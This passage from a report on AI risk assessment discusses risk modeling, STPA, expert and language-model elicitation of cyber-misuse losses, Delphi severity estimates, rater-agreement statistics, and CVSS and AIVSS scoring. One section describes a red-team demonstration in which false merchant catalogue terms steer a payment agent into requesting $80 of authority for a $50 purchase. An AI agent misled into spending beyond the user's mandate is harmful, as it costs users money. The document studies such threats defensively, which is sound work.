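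Attackers change their environment on purpose. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing attacker who uses 100 failed attempts to design the next one. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 10%. If the chance per attempt doubled after every 20 attempts, it would be about 46%. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider dependencies between steps, the number of opportunities for each step and whether someone will deliberately exploit the system. These are the right factors to consider, but assessors still have to guess how fast attackers learn.

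Models also change between versions, so evidence about one may not apply to the next. Under the framework, assessors state which versions an assessment covers and repeat it after major updates, newly discovered attacks or a set interval, with a named person responsible. An assessment can cover a whole product line, including future models, but the ratings for future models should be provisional because nobody has tested them.

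The last objection is false precision, since a number can look more reliable than the guesses behind it. Touzet and colleagues support quantification but warn that people give numbers too much weight. Wisakanto and colleagues respond that they use tenfold bands to avoid "spurious precision" and require written reasons for every rating. However, wide bands don't stop errors from multiplying. If assessors underestimate each of three steps by a factor of ten, the total is too low by a factor of 1,000, or three bands. A report should therefore give the lowest and highest plausible bands for the whole path as well as the chosen one.

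These objections are weak for a narrow system in a stable environment, where staff can count errors, but strong for a general-purpose model facing clever attackers. For such a model, the probabilities are more useful for comparing safeguards than for certifying that the model is safe.

### Hazard analysis without probabilities

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) avoids the problem by not using probabilities. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it as part of a movement in safety engineering. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes how this movement shifted attention from separate components to the interactions between software, equipment and people.

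The argument for leaving out probabilities is that software doesn't wear out like a pump. Conventional software does the same thing each time it gets the same input in the same state, so its dangerous behaviour usually comes from a flaw in the design or from instructions that don't suit the situation. Testing a thousand copies won't reveal how often the design is wrong. Many AI models choose their outputs partly at random, but their serious flaws still come largely from training and design. Supporters of statistical testing can reply that inputs vary even if the software doesn't, so failures have a measurable frequency in a known environment. This holds for the railway software, but not when nobody knows what inputs a system will receive.

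An STPA study has four steps, shown here for the benefits software:

1. **Define the losses.** A claimant loses income to which they are entitled.
2. **Draw the controls.** The model sends flags to caseworkers, caseworkers instruct the payment system, and appeal officers can reverse their decisions.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** These are instructions that are missing, wrong, badly timed, or that stop too soon or last too long. One is an order to restart payments that arrives a month late.
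4. **Explain how each could happen.** The appeals office updates its records overnight, but the payment system reads them only once a month.

Every part in this example works as its designers intended, so a search for broken components would find nothing. The analysis also suggests making the payment system read the records daily, and assessors can see that this would help without estimating a probability.

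*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument for controlling an advanced AI model. The analysis identified causes that a less structured one might miss. Mylius recommends using STPA alongside capability thresholds and model tests, not instead of them.

STPA can't show which of 100 unsafe actions matters most, or whether the remaining risk is below a numerical limit. It also depends on agreement about what counts as a loss. Agreement is easy for a plane crash, as *From Silos to Systems* points out, but harder for some effects of AI. Two teams could disagree about whether a one-day payment delay counts as a loss.

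The two methods can work together. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. The benefits agency could use STPA to find the late restart order and the alarm that shares its data with the tests. It could then estimate probabilities for the steps it can count, such as missed flags. For the rest, it could set a fixed rule, for example that no update may stop payments until a caseworker has confirmed each one.

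## Expert probability estimates for cyber misuse and other AI harms

When failures can't be counted, assessors who want a probability must rely on estimates from people. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect these estimates. Researchers ask specialists for numbers and how sure they are of them, then combine the answers. Two projects applied this method to AI in 2025. SaferAI, a French non-profit, estimated the yearly cost of cyberattacks by people who use AI. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked a large panel how severe the harm from 24 AI risks would be by 2030.

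### How SaferAI calculates a loss

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. At one end is an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments, and at the other a state agency that steals missile designs. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general procedure. Every model multiplies four factors:

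**Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues split it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and leave out any step the attack could succeed without. For each step, experts have to imagine an attacker who has completed the earlier ones and estimate the chance that this attacker completes the step. The probabilities can then be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent.

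The team first estimates each factor for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers no real help. It then re-estimates them for AI at several levels of capability and calls the increase "uplift".

### Ransomware against a small business

In one scenario, a group of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public-facing web application. The group copies the company's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of such groups by narrowing down a larger population:

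1. About 700 "affiliates" use ransomware supplied by larger criminal operations.
2. About 200 of them are groups with the necessary skill.
3. Of those, 80 attack companies of this size.
4. Of those, 32 both steal and encrypt data.
5. About ten of the 32 get in through software flaws.

Each group makes about 200 attempts a year. Apart from steps that nearly always succeed, an attempt has five hurdles:

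| Step | Baseline chance of success |
|---|---|
| Break into the network | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Spread to other computers | 65% |
| Encrypt the data | 80% |

The product is about 11%, so ten groups making 200 attempts each would succeed about 220 times a year. Roughly 30% of victims pay. If each paid $100,000, the average the criminals hope for, ransoms would total about $6.6 million a year. If recovery cost every victim $400,000, an invented figure, ransoms and recovery together would cost about $94 million a year.

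Small amounts of help from AI have a large combined effect in a model like this. If AI raised each of the five probabilities by ten percentage points, the chance of success would double to 23%. If it also brought in five more groups and let every group make 300 attempts, there would be about 1,000 successful attacks a year.

Murray and colleagues published the steps behind their estimate for this scenario, partly so that experts could find exactly where they disagree. In their sources, the share of ransomware attacks that involve data theft ranges from 30% to 96%, and they chose 40% for attackers who both steal and encrypt data. Using 83%, another published figure, would roughly double the estimated number of groups.

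The number of attempts is also doubtful. One calculation, based on past attacks, gave 350 a year by assuming three or four successes per person and ten people per group. The assumption about successes rests partly on LockBit, a large ransomware operation that had about three victims a year per affiliate. But elsewhere in the model an affiliate can be a whole group, in which case the same calculation gives about 30 attempts. The error matters less because the team relied mainly on a separate estimate of how much work ten people can do, which gave 150.

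### From benchmark scores to estimates

Murray and colleagues linked these factors to AI capability through two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them. Experts went through tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each one, estimated a factor assuming criminals had an AI that could solve that task and every easier one. This lets the model produce estimates for AI that doesn't exist yet.

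Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, though. The team's best BountyBench result came from an OpenAI system that solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. Including the 15th would have brought the total to 120. The system had solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones.

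The benchmarks also cover only part of what criminals do. Many of the experts found it hard to infer from hacking tasks whether an AI would help someone negotiate a ransom.

### People and language models as estimators

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and task, they gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then gave a second round of estimates individually. The process took so much work that the experts covered only the small-business ransomware scenario.

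For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team prompted to play five specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. The team also ran the model on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the human panel. Its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

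Such gaps multiply, and the human panel's estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's. The choice of estimator could therefore determine whether a system exceeds an acceptance limit.

Neither the language model nor the human experts were fully consistent. The model sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt stated that this AI could also solve all the easier ones. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing.

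The five simulated specialists agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that the specialists were right, because all five were the same model with different instructions. Their agreement is therefore closer to repeatability than to reproducibility.

### From separate estimates to a range of losses

Murray and colleagues kept the human and language-model estimates separate. Within each group, they fitted a probability curve to every answer and ran a Monte Carlo simulation in which each run used the curves of one randomly chosen expert.

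Using one expert's estimates in each run keeps related beliefs together. For example, one expert might expect ten attackers with a 20% success rate, while another expects 40 attackers with a 5% rate. If both expect 100 attempts per attacker, both predict 200 successful attacks. Combining one expert's number of attackers with the other's success rate would give 50 or 800, which neither expert believes.

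The simulation also preserves disagreement among experts. For the human panel, the average loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated losses because a few very high values raised it. A company that set a limit on the average loss could therefore reject a model that would pass a limit on the median loss.

According to the language model's estimates, the best AI of October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks would increase them further. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios.

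In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, expected losses fell. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall was an artefact of its ranges. These were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the simulation calculates the average by adding the lowest value, four times the best guess and the highest value, then dividing by six. Limits of 1 and 40 attackers with a best guess of ten give an average of 13.5. Limits of 5 and 15 with the same best guess give ten, so the expected loss falls by about a quarter.

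The models assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond, which probably inflates the estimated losses. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and don't treat rare, extreme losses separately, which probably has the opposite effect. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

### MIT FutureTech's Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT FutureTech's survey of 272 experts, covered many more risks in much less detail. It is a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Participants rated only risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to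 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, participants spread 100 points over the five levels of severity twice, once for "business as usual", which MIT FutureTech defined as existing practices with no additional safeguards specific to AI, and once for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. These are two of the ten kinds of harm on the scale:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
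|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

No severity level covers a loss of $50 billion. The columns for deaths and dollars also don't match well. The threshold for catastrophe equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, whereas most of the levels in Wisakanto and colleagues' framework use $10 million per death. An expert who gives 20 points to "catastrophic" may therefore be thinking of expensive cyberattacks rather than mass death.

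These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
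| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Even with safeguards, none fell below 5%.

The intervals show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how much its members disagreed. About 120 experts rated dangerous capabilities, and the interval around their average is almost ten points wide. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 points among their answers, which is more than the average itself. Many experts probably put the chance of catastrophe near zero while a minority put it very high. The study also reports that experts diverged sharply on catastrophic outcomes, although their estimates of average harm clustered around "substantial".

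### What a single matrix cell loses

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example of a probability distribution over severity levels: 20% negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. An officer using the matrix from Australia's pilot would have to reduce this to one cell. If the matrix's five severity levels correspond to these five, a 50% chance of substantial harm or worse is "possible" and "moderate", which gives a medium rating. A 5% chance of catastrophe is "unlikely" and "severe", which gives a high rating. The officer could choose either cell to describe the same belief, and the recorded cell would not show that the other was available.

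An average loses information too. With the levels numbered from 1 to 5, this distribution has an average severity of 2.55, the same as one with 45% minor, 55% substantial and no chance of anything worse. In the survey results, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same average of 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe differ by five percentage points.

The average also treats the steps between levels as equal, which is the usual problem with ordinal scales. In the example, the catastrophic level contributes only a tenth of the average of 2.55. If each level is instead valued at the smallest financial loss it covers, the catastrophic level accounts for more than 99% of the expected loss. An organisation that collects full distributions should therefore keep them and set a separate limit on the probability of the worst level.

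### Agreement before and after discussion

Both projects let experts see one another's views before giving final answers. Discussion can remove false disagreement, such as when two people have read a definition differently, but it can also pull people toward the majority. For example, two experts who put a risk at 10% and 60% might see that the group's median is 25% and revise their answers to 20% and 35%. Their answers would then be 15 percentage points apart instead of 50, but if the true probability is 60%, their average would have moved further from it, from 35% to 27.5%.

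Agreement after discussion therefore can't show that a method is reproducible. The first-round answers are better evidence, because the experts gave them separately. Another test is to run the whole procedure with a second panel and compare the two final results, but neither project did this. MIT FutureTech also pre-filled participants' previous answers in later rounds, which saved time but made it easy to leave an answer unchanged without reconsidering it.

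The study set a strict standard for consensus, but only for its questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and most had to match it exactly. Of the risk and group pairs with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the scale itself, because answers can differ from a median at the top of the scale in only one direction.

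### Scoring estimates against outcomes

Researchers often score probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Over many questions, forecasters score well if they are well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the events they consider 10% likely happen, and if they can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

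For ordered levels such as MIT FutureTech's, the ranked probability score applies the same calculation to the chance of harm at or below each level, then adds up the results. A near miss costs less than a wide one. These are the scores for the two distributions with an average of 2.55:

| Forecast | Score if harm is substantial | Score if harm is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over all five levels | 0.33 | 1.83 |
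| Only minor or substantial | 0.20 | 2.20 |

The narrower forecast scores better if nothing terrible happens, so it takes many outcomes to show which forecaster has better judgment.

Nobody can fully score the Delphi forecasts until the five years end in September 2030, and even then the forecasts will cover only 24 risks, some of which overlap. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, there would be a 15% chance that none occurred. That chance would be higher if catastrophes tend to happen together. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be only modest evidence that the panel was too pessimistic.

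Scoring also requires deciding how much harm AI caused. One participant raised the case of a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so they miss out on transplants. The participant asked whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those beyond what the likely alternative would have caused. SaferAI's models avoid this ambiguity by starting from a baseline without AI.

For now, the Delphi results can only be compared with other forecasts. The study describes its estimates as broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, a gap that could be as large as the difference between a 10% risk and a 1% risk. Forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one of them defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. The study also cites evidence that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities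 than forecasters with good records do. Its participants may be more worried than most, since some nominated themselves and all rated their own specialties.

SaferAI's estimates of uplift are harder to check, because nobody can observe the same criminals with and without AI. Controlled trials could measure some of the effect, but they are expensive, and no one can run a realistic trial of a state attacking a weapons maker. There are also few other estimates to compare them with. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* points out that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber capabilities could cause harm.

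The ransomware baseline allows a rough check. According to one of the team's sources, ransomware gangs claimed 600 to 800 attacks a month, or about 8,400 a year. Applying the team's shares for company size, double extortion and software flaws leaves about 390 a year, by attackers of every skill level. The model's figure of 220 for skilled groups is plausible by comparison. However, both numbers depend on the same three shares, so the comparison can't reveal errors in them.

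Neither project appears to have published a systematic comparison of its estimates with later events. Both could check their accuracy sooner by adding questions that can be answered within months, such as how many victims ransomware gangs will list in the next quarter. Estimates from experts and language models that did badly on these questions would deserve less weight on others. Good scores on frequent events would not prove good judgment about unprecedented disasters. For example, GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as a blackout of about 100 million people for roughly a week, which would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack so far.

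## Two experiments on whether assessors agree about AI security ratings

Researchers can test right away whether assessors agree, while it may take years to find out whether a forecast of catastrophe was right. Two studies tested agreement on AI security ratings in 2026. In *Beyond the Mandate*, eight people who rated threats to a payment system agreed almost perfectly. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, reported that two assessors gave the same score to only 60% of security controls. Part of this gap comes from differences in what the studies counted and which statistics they used.

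### Why 90% agreement can score below zero

Suppose two assessors rate the same 20 risks as medium or high. Both choose medium for 18 of them, and each chooses high once, for a different risk:

| | Second assessor: medium | Second assessor: high |
|---|---|---|
| **First assessor: medium** | 18 | 1 |
| **First assessor: high** | 1 | 0 |

Their raw agreement is 90%. But two people who almost always choose medium will often agree even if they pay no attention to the risks. Cohen's kappa, the best-known agreement statistic, corrects for this:

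**Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each assessor used each level. Here each chose medium 95% of the time, so two people choosing at random with those frequencies would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The real assessors agreed slightly less often than that, so kappa is about −0.05.

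The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction, AC1. He assumed that assessors guess on only some of the risks, and that lopsided ratings indicate little guessing. With two levels, chance agreement is then 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, and AC1 is about 0.89.

Both calculations are correct. If the assessors had agreed that nine risks were medium and nine were high, and disagreed on the other two, raw agreement would still be 90%, and kappa and AC1 would both be 0.80. The two statistics diverge only when most ratings fall at one level.

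The table is more informative than either AC1 or kappa, and the better choice between the two depends on what the organisation wants to know. AC1 is a reasonable guide to how often these assessors will give the same answer about similar risks, but a poor one to whether they can pick out high risks, since each assessor rated one risk high that the other rated medium. Kappa reflects that failure, although two high ratings are too few to prove much.

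*Beyond the Mandate* contains a real case of the same problem. Two security specialists checked whether 16 threats in its catalogue were distinct from the others. The first labelled 15 distinct and one overlapping, and the second labelled all 16 distinct. They agreed on 94% of the labels, but kappa is zero, because someone who wrote "distinct" every time without reading the threats would have agreed with the first specialist just as often.

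### Partial credit for near misses

Kappa and AC1 count every disagreement equally, but on an ordinal scale a low rating is further from high than a medium one is. Weighted kappa gives assessors partial credit when their ratings are close. On a four-level scale, the usual weights are:

| Distance between ratings | Credit with linear weights | Credit with quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | 100% | 100% |
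| One level | 67% | 89% |
| Two levels | 33% | 56% |
| Three levels | 0% | 0% |

AC2 is AC1 with weights of this kind. Krippendorff's alpha, another common statistic, compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the risks. It can also use weights, and it works with any number of assessors, even if they don't all rate every risk. Like kappa, it drops when most ratings fall at one level. For the 20 risks above, alpha is about −0.03.

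Choosing the weights is a value judgment. Quadratic weights treat a two-level disagreement as four times as bad as a one-level disagreement, which assumes that the levels are evenly spaced. They also barely penalise one-level disagreements, which is hard to justify if an organisation launches medium-risk systems and blocks high-risk ones.

### Eight raters and 25 payment threats

Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets AI agents shop and pay for people. Digital signatures prove that the user approved a purchase, but an attacker can mislead the agent before anyone signs. In one demonstration from *Beyond the Mandate*, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50, but false terms in a merchant's catalogue help persuade the agent to request authority to spend $80.

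The study lists 48 such threats and rates them with the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AIVSS comes from OWASP, a software security organisation, which published the version used here, 0.5, as a draft for comment. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0–10 scale for the severity of software flaws. It then adds ten factors that can make an AI agent more dangerous, such as autonomy, memory and access to tools, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1:

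**AIVSS = (CVSS score + sum of the ten factors) ÷ 2 × threat maturity × mitigation factor**

The study set threat maturity to 0.97 because researchers had demonstrated the attacks but nobody had seen them in real use. It set the mitigation factor to 1, for no safeguards, so the scores describe inherent risk. One attack, misleading an agent before the signature, scores 8.3 on CVSS and 6.5 on the ten factors, which gives an AIVSS score of 7.2. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, and those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high.

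One person produced the original scores. Eight others, from universities and industry, then independently rated threats from a sample of 25. After two practice examples, each rated 15 threats, consisting of five that everyone rated and one of two batches of ten. That produced 120 ratings. For each threat, a rater supplied 21 inputs, 11 for CVSS and one for each of the ten agent factors. The researchers calculated the scores and severity bands themselves.

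| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AC2, quadratic weights | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, quadratic weights | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |
| Exact agreement between pairs of raters | 92.3% | 84.6% to 98.0% |

The raters also matched the original band in 111 of 120 cases. Before the test, the researchers had decided that the lower end of the interval for AC2 should be at least 0.61, a figure from a 1977 guide to interpreting kappa. AC2 easily met this target, but the interval for alpha extends well below 0.61. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has validated this cutoff for AC2 with quadratic weights.

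### What raised the agreement

The questionnaire made agreement easier by describing each threat and specifying the system design in which it applied, so raters had little room to imagine different events. This is a sensible way to test a scale, but it doesn't show whether eight teams identifying threats themselves would have found the same ones.

Calculating the bands from 21 inputs also hid disagreement. Changing one agent factor by half a point moves the AIVSS score by only about 0.24. If one rater's answers give a score of 5.5 and another rates five of the ten factors half a point higher, the second score is 6.7 and both are medium. Close to a boundary, though, a small disagreement can change the band. If a rater lowered a single factor by half a point, the threat that scored 7.2 would drop to 6.9, from high to medium. The researchers deliberately included threats near that boundary,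 which made the test harder. But they published agreement only for the bands, so readers can't tell how often the raters disagreed about the inputs.

Most threats also fall in the medium band, and only eight of the 48 reach the high band in any system design. The formula contributes to this skew, because averaging pulls scores toward the middle. Reusing a signed payment approval has a CVSS score of 8.9, near the top of the scale, but in the simplest design its agent factors add up to 4, so its AIVSS score is 6.3. With the same factors, even a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 would be medium. When most threats are medium, raters will often agree whatever they think of the details. This skew probably explains most of the gap between AC2 and alpha. It may also explain why alpha's interval is so wide, since alpha depends heavily on the few threats outside the medium band.

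Quadratic weights raised AC2 further. On a five-band scale from none to critical, they give two raters who choose neighbouring bands 94% of the credit for exact agreement. But whether a threat was rated medium or high mattered a lot in this study, because the researchers built demonstration attacks and proposed defences only for the high threats.

The exact agreement of 92.3% is therefore the most useful of the three results, with alpha as a warning about the skew. This agreement is still good evidence that people can reproduce AIVSS bands when someone else has written clear threat descriptions. However, it applies to version 0.5, and OWASP has since released version 0.8, which includes a caveat about treating ordinal scales as if their steps were equal.

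### Two assessors and 30 security controls

Huang and colleagues wanted to make security assessments reproducible by automating everything after the first step. An assessor inspects a project's files and scores each security control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). A program then applies fixed rules to those scores to rate the feasibility of each of 54 attack techniques from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

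The researchers used the 15 of the full method's 62 controls that they could check in public code. Two assessors independently scored these controls for KServe and vLLM, two open-source programs for running AI models. Both assessors worked from the same frozen copy of the code and the same list of permitted files.

They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were within one level in 29 (96.7%). Kappa is 0.41 without weights, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. All three values come from the same 30 pairs of scores, and quoting only the quadratic value would make the method sound much more reliable.

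The published individual scores show that in nine of the 18 agreements, both assessors found no evidence of the control and scored it 0. They agreed in only nine (43%) of the 21 cases where at least one of them found evidence. Neither was much stricter overall. Their average scores were 0.93 and 1.03, so comparing averages would have missed almost all of the disagreement.

The experiment was small. If the 30 cases were independent, the 95% interval for exact agreement would run from about 42% to 75%.

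The published scores also make it possible to calculate the statistics that the payment study used:

| | Payment threats | Security controls |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 92.3% | 60% |
| AC2, quadratic weights | 0.984 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, quadratic weights | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The studies look very different on exact agreement but quite similar on alpha. Even assessors who disagreed on 40% of the controls have an AC2 far above 0.61, so a high AC2 with quadratic weights is weak evidence that assessors usually choose the same level. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Huang and colleagues, who measured agreement on single inputs, whereas the payment study measured it after combining 21 inputs.

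### Controls that exist only on paper

Many of the disagreements involved controls that a project's documents describe but its code doesn't enforce. Scanning for security flaws is the clearest case. The rubric gives 0 if the project never scans, 1 for occasional scans, 2 for scheduled scans, and 3 if the project also blocks new code that fails. A document stating that the team scans its code doesn't fit any of these levels, because it is evidence of what the team intends. For KServe, one assessor scored this control 0 and the other 2, the only gap of two levels in the experiment. For vLLM, the assessor who had given KServe a 0 gave a 2, and the other gave a 1.

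Assessors could have the same dispute about the benefits software. One assessor reads in the procedure manual that caseworkers check every flag, and gives credit for the safeguard. Another gives credit only if the payment system refuses to stop a payment until a caseworker has recorded a reason. Both are looking at real evidence, but the first looks at the written policy and the second at whether the software enforces it. Huang and colleagues suggest tying such controls to more specific evidence. A rubric could, for instance, cap the score for a written policy at 1 and require logs or working code for anything higher.

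After the test, the two assessors re-examined the evidence together and kept the lower score wherever the evidence was still ambiguous. This rule is cautious, but like Australia's rule for disagreements, it makes larger teams' ratings more pessimistic.

### What fixed rules leave to the assessor

Huang and colleagues used a computer to prove that their rules behave as intended, for example that strengthening a control can never make an attack more feasible. But as with Canada's questionnaire, two people are guaranteed to get the same result only if they enter the same scores.

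The rules can even enlarge a small disagreement. The method treats some defences as essential against each attack. If any essential defence scores 0, the attack gets the maximum feasibility rating of 3, but if the weakest scores 1, the rating is 2. Seven of the 12 disagreements were between 0 and a higher score. For example, one assessor gave KServe 1 for limiting how many requests a user can send, and the other gave it 0. If an essential defence against an attack depends on that limit, the two assessors would get different ratings for the attack unless another essential defence also scored 0.

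The researchers expect such disagreements to have mostly local effects, and another of their experiments offers some support. They added code scanning and an automatically generated list of software components to a copy of KServe, which raised one control's score from 0 to 3 and another's from 0 to 2. Only one of the 54 attack ratings changed, because weaknesses elsewhere still determined the others. Running the rules on the second assessor's scores would have been a more direct test, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

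People also have to choose the rules. Under a stricter version, in which every control linked to a defence was essential, all 54 attacks got the maximum rating in all five projects studied. Two assessors using that version would probably agree perfectly, but they couldn't tell from the ratings which project was safer.

### Inconsistent scores for ordinary software flaws

CVSS supplies 11 of the 21 inputs in the payment study, and researchers have examined its consistency on a much larger scale. These studies used CVSS 3.1, which has eight metrics, while AIVSS builds on version 4.0, which redefines some of them.

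In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four security flaws each. The study used common flaws and focused on three metrics that experienced users had found difficult, so its results describe the harder parts of the scale. One flaw let an attacker plant code on a web page to run in visitors' browsers. According to the official examples, visiting the page counts as user interaction, but only 58% of participants rated it that way. Participants also split about 60 to 40 on every flaw when rating "scope", which covers whether an attack affects anything beyond the flawed component.

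Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the problems again. About 43% of the severity ratings changed, and 68% of the people changed at least one. This poor repeatability also limits reproducibility, because people who don't agree with their own earlier ratings are unlikely to agree reliably with anyone else's.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while rating were more accurate, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation in accuracy. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the wording of the metrics and the documents matters more than who does the rating.

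Their agreement statistic, Finn's coefficient, can depend heavily on how far apart the chosen levels are on the scale. For one flaw, participants split 70 to 30 between "network" and "local" attacks, and the coefficient was 0.33. For another, about 60% chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent network", and the coefficient was 0.75. The second coefficient was higher because the two main answers are next to each other on the scale, even though participants were no more likely to choose the same answer.

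One participant admitted to falsely answering that the attacker needed physical access in order to get the low score they thought the problem deserved. A formula can't prevent this, but the payment study made it harder by asking raters only for the inputs and not letting them calculate the score.

Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared scores that organisations had published in the course of their normal work. One set came from the US National Vulnerability Database and the other from the companies and other bodies that register flaws, such as Microsoft. The scores differed for around 61% of the about 44,000 flaws that both sides had scored. Of the registering bodies, 73% disagreed with the database on at least one metric for a typical flaw.

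Some of those disagreements were legitimate. A company that ships an operating system with extra protection switched on can correctly give a flaw a lower score than the database does. Vague descriptions can also make assessors look less consistent than they are. Microsoft gave differing ratings within 71% of the groups of flaws that had identical descriptions. The figure fell to 47% when Zhang and colleagues compared only flaws that also had the same type and affected the same product, which still leaves a lot of variation unexplained.

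Agreement could also be misleading. For a flaw in runC, a program that isolates software in containers, the database and two other sources recorded that an attacker needed no special privileges, but two analysts who had carried out the attack said it required full administrator rights inside the container.

Consistency seems to have improved since the start of 2025. On a looser measure, the share of registering bodies that typically disagreed with the database on at least one metric fell from 48% to 16%. But this measure counts a flaw as agreed if only the registering body scored it, so the share would also fall if the database scored fewer flaws. If consistency did improve, better descriptions are a plausible cause, since the share of descriptions with ten words or fewer dropped from over 20% to 2.4%.

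### Failure mode and effects analysis

Hospitals have a similar problem with failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering. A team lists the ways a process can fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detectability, with higher scores for failures that are harder to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. NVIDIA's hazard score, described earlier, uses detectability in much the same way.

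Multiplying scores makes disagreements larger. If one rater gives a failure 4 on all three scales and another gives it 6, their totals are 64 and 216. Raters can also differ by much more than two points on a scale. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre rated 34 possible failures. For half of them, individual scores differed by more than five points on at least one scale. Averaging hides these extremes. In one group of raters in *Real-time gated proton therapy*, the highest individual risk priority number was 320, but the highest average was 207.

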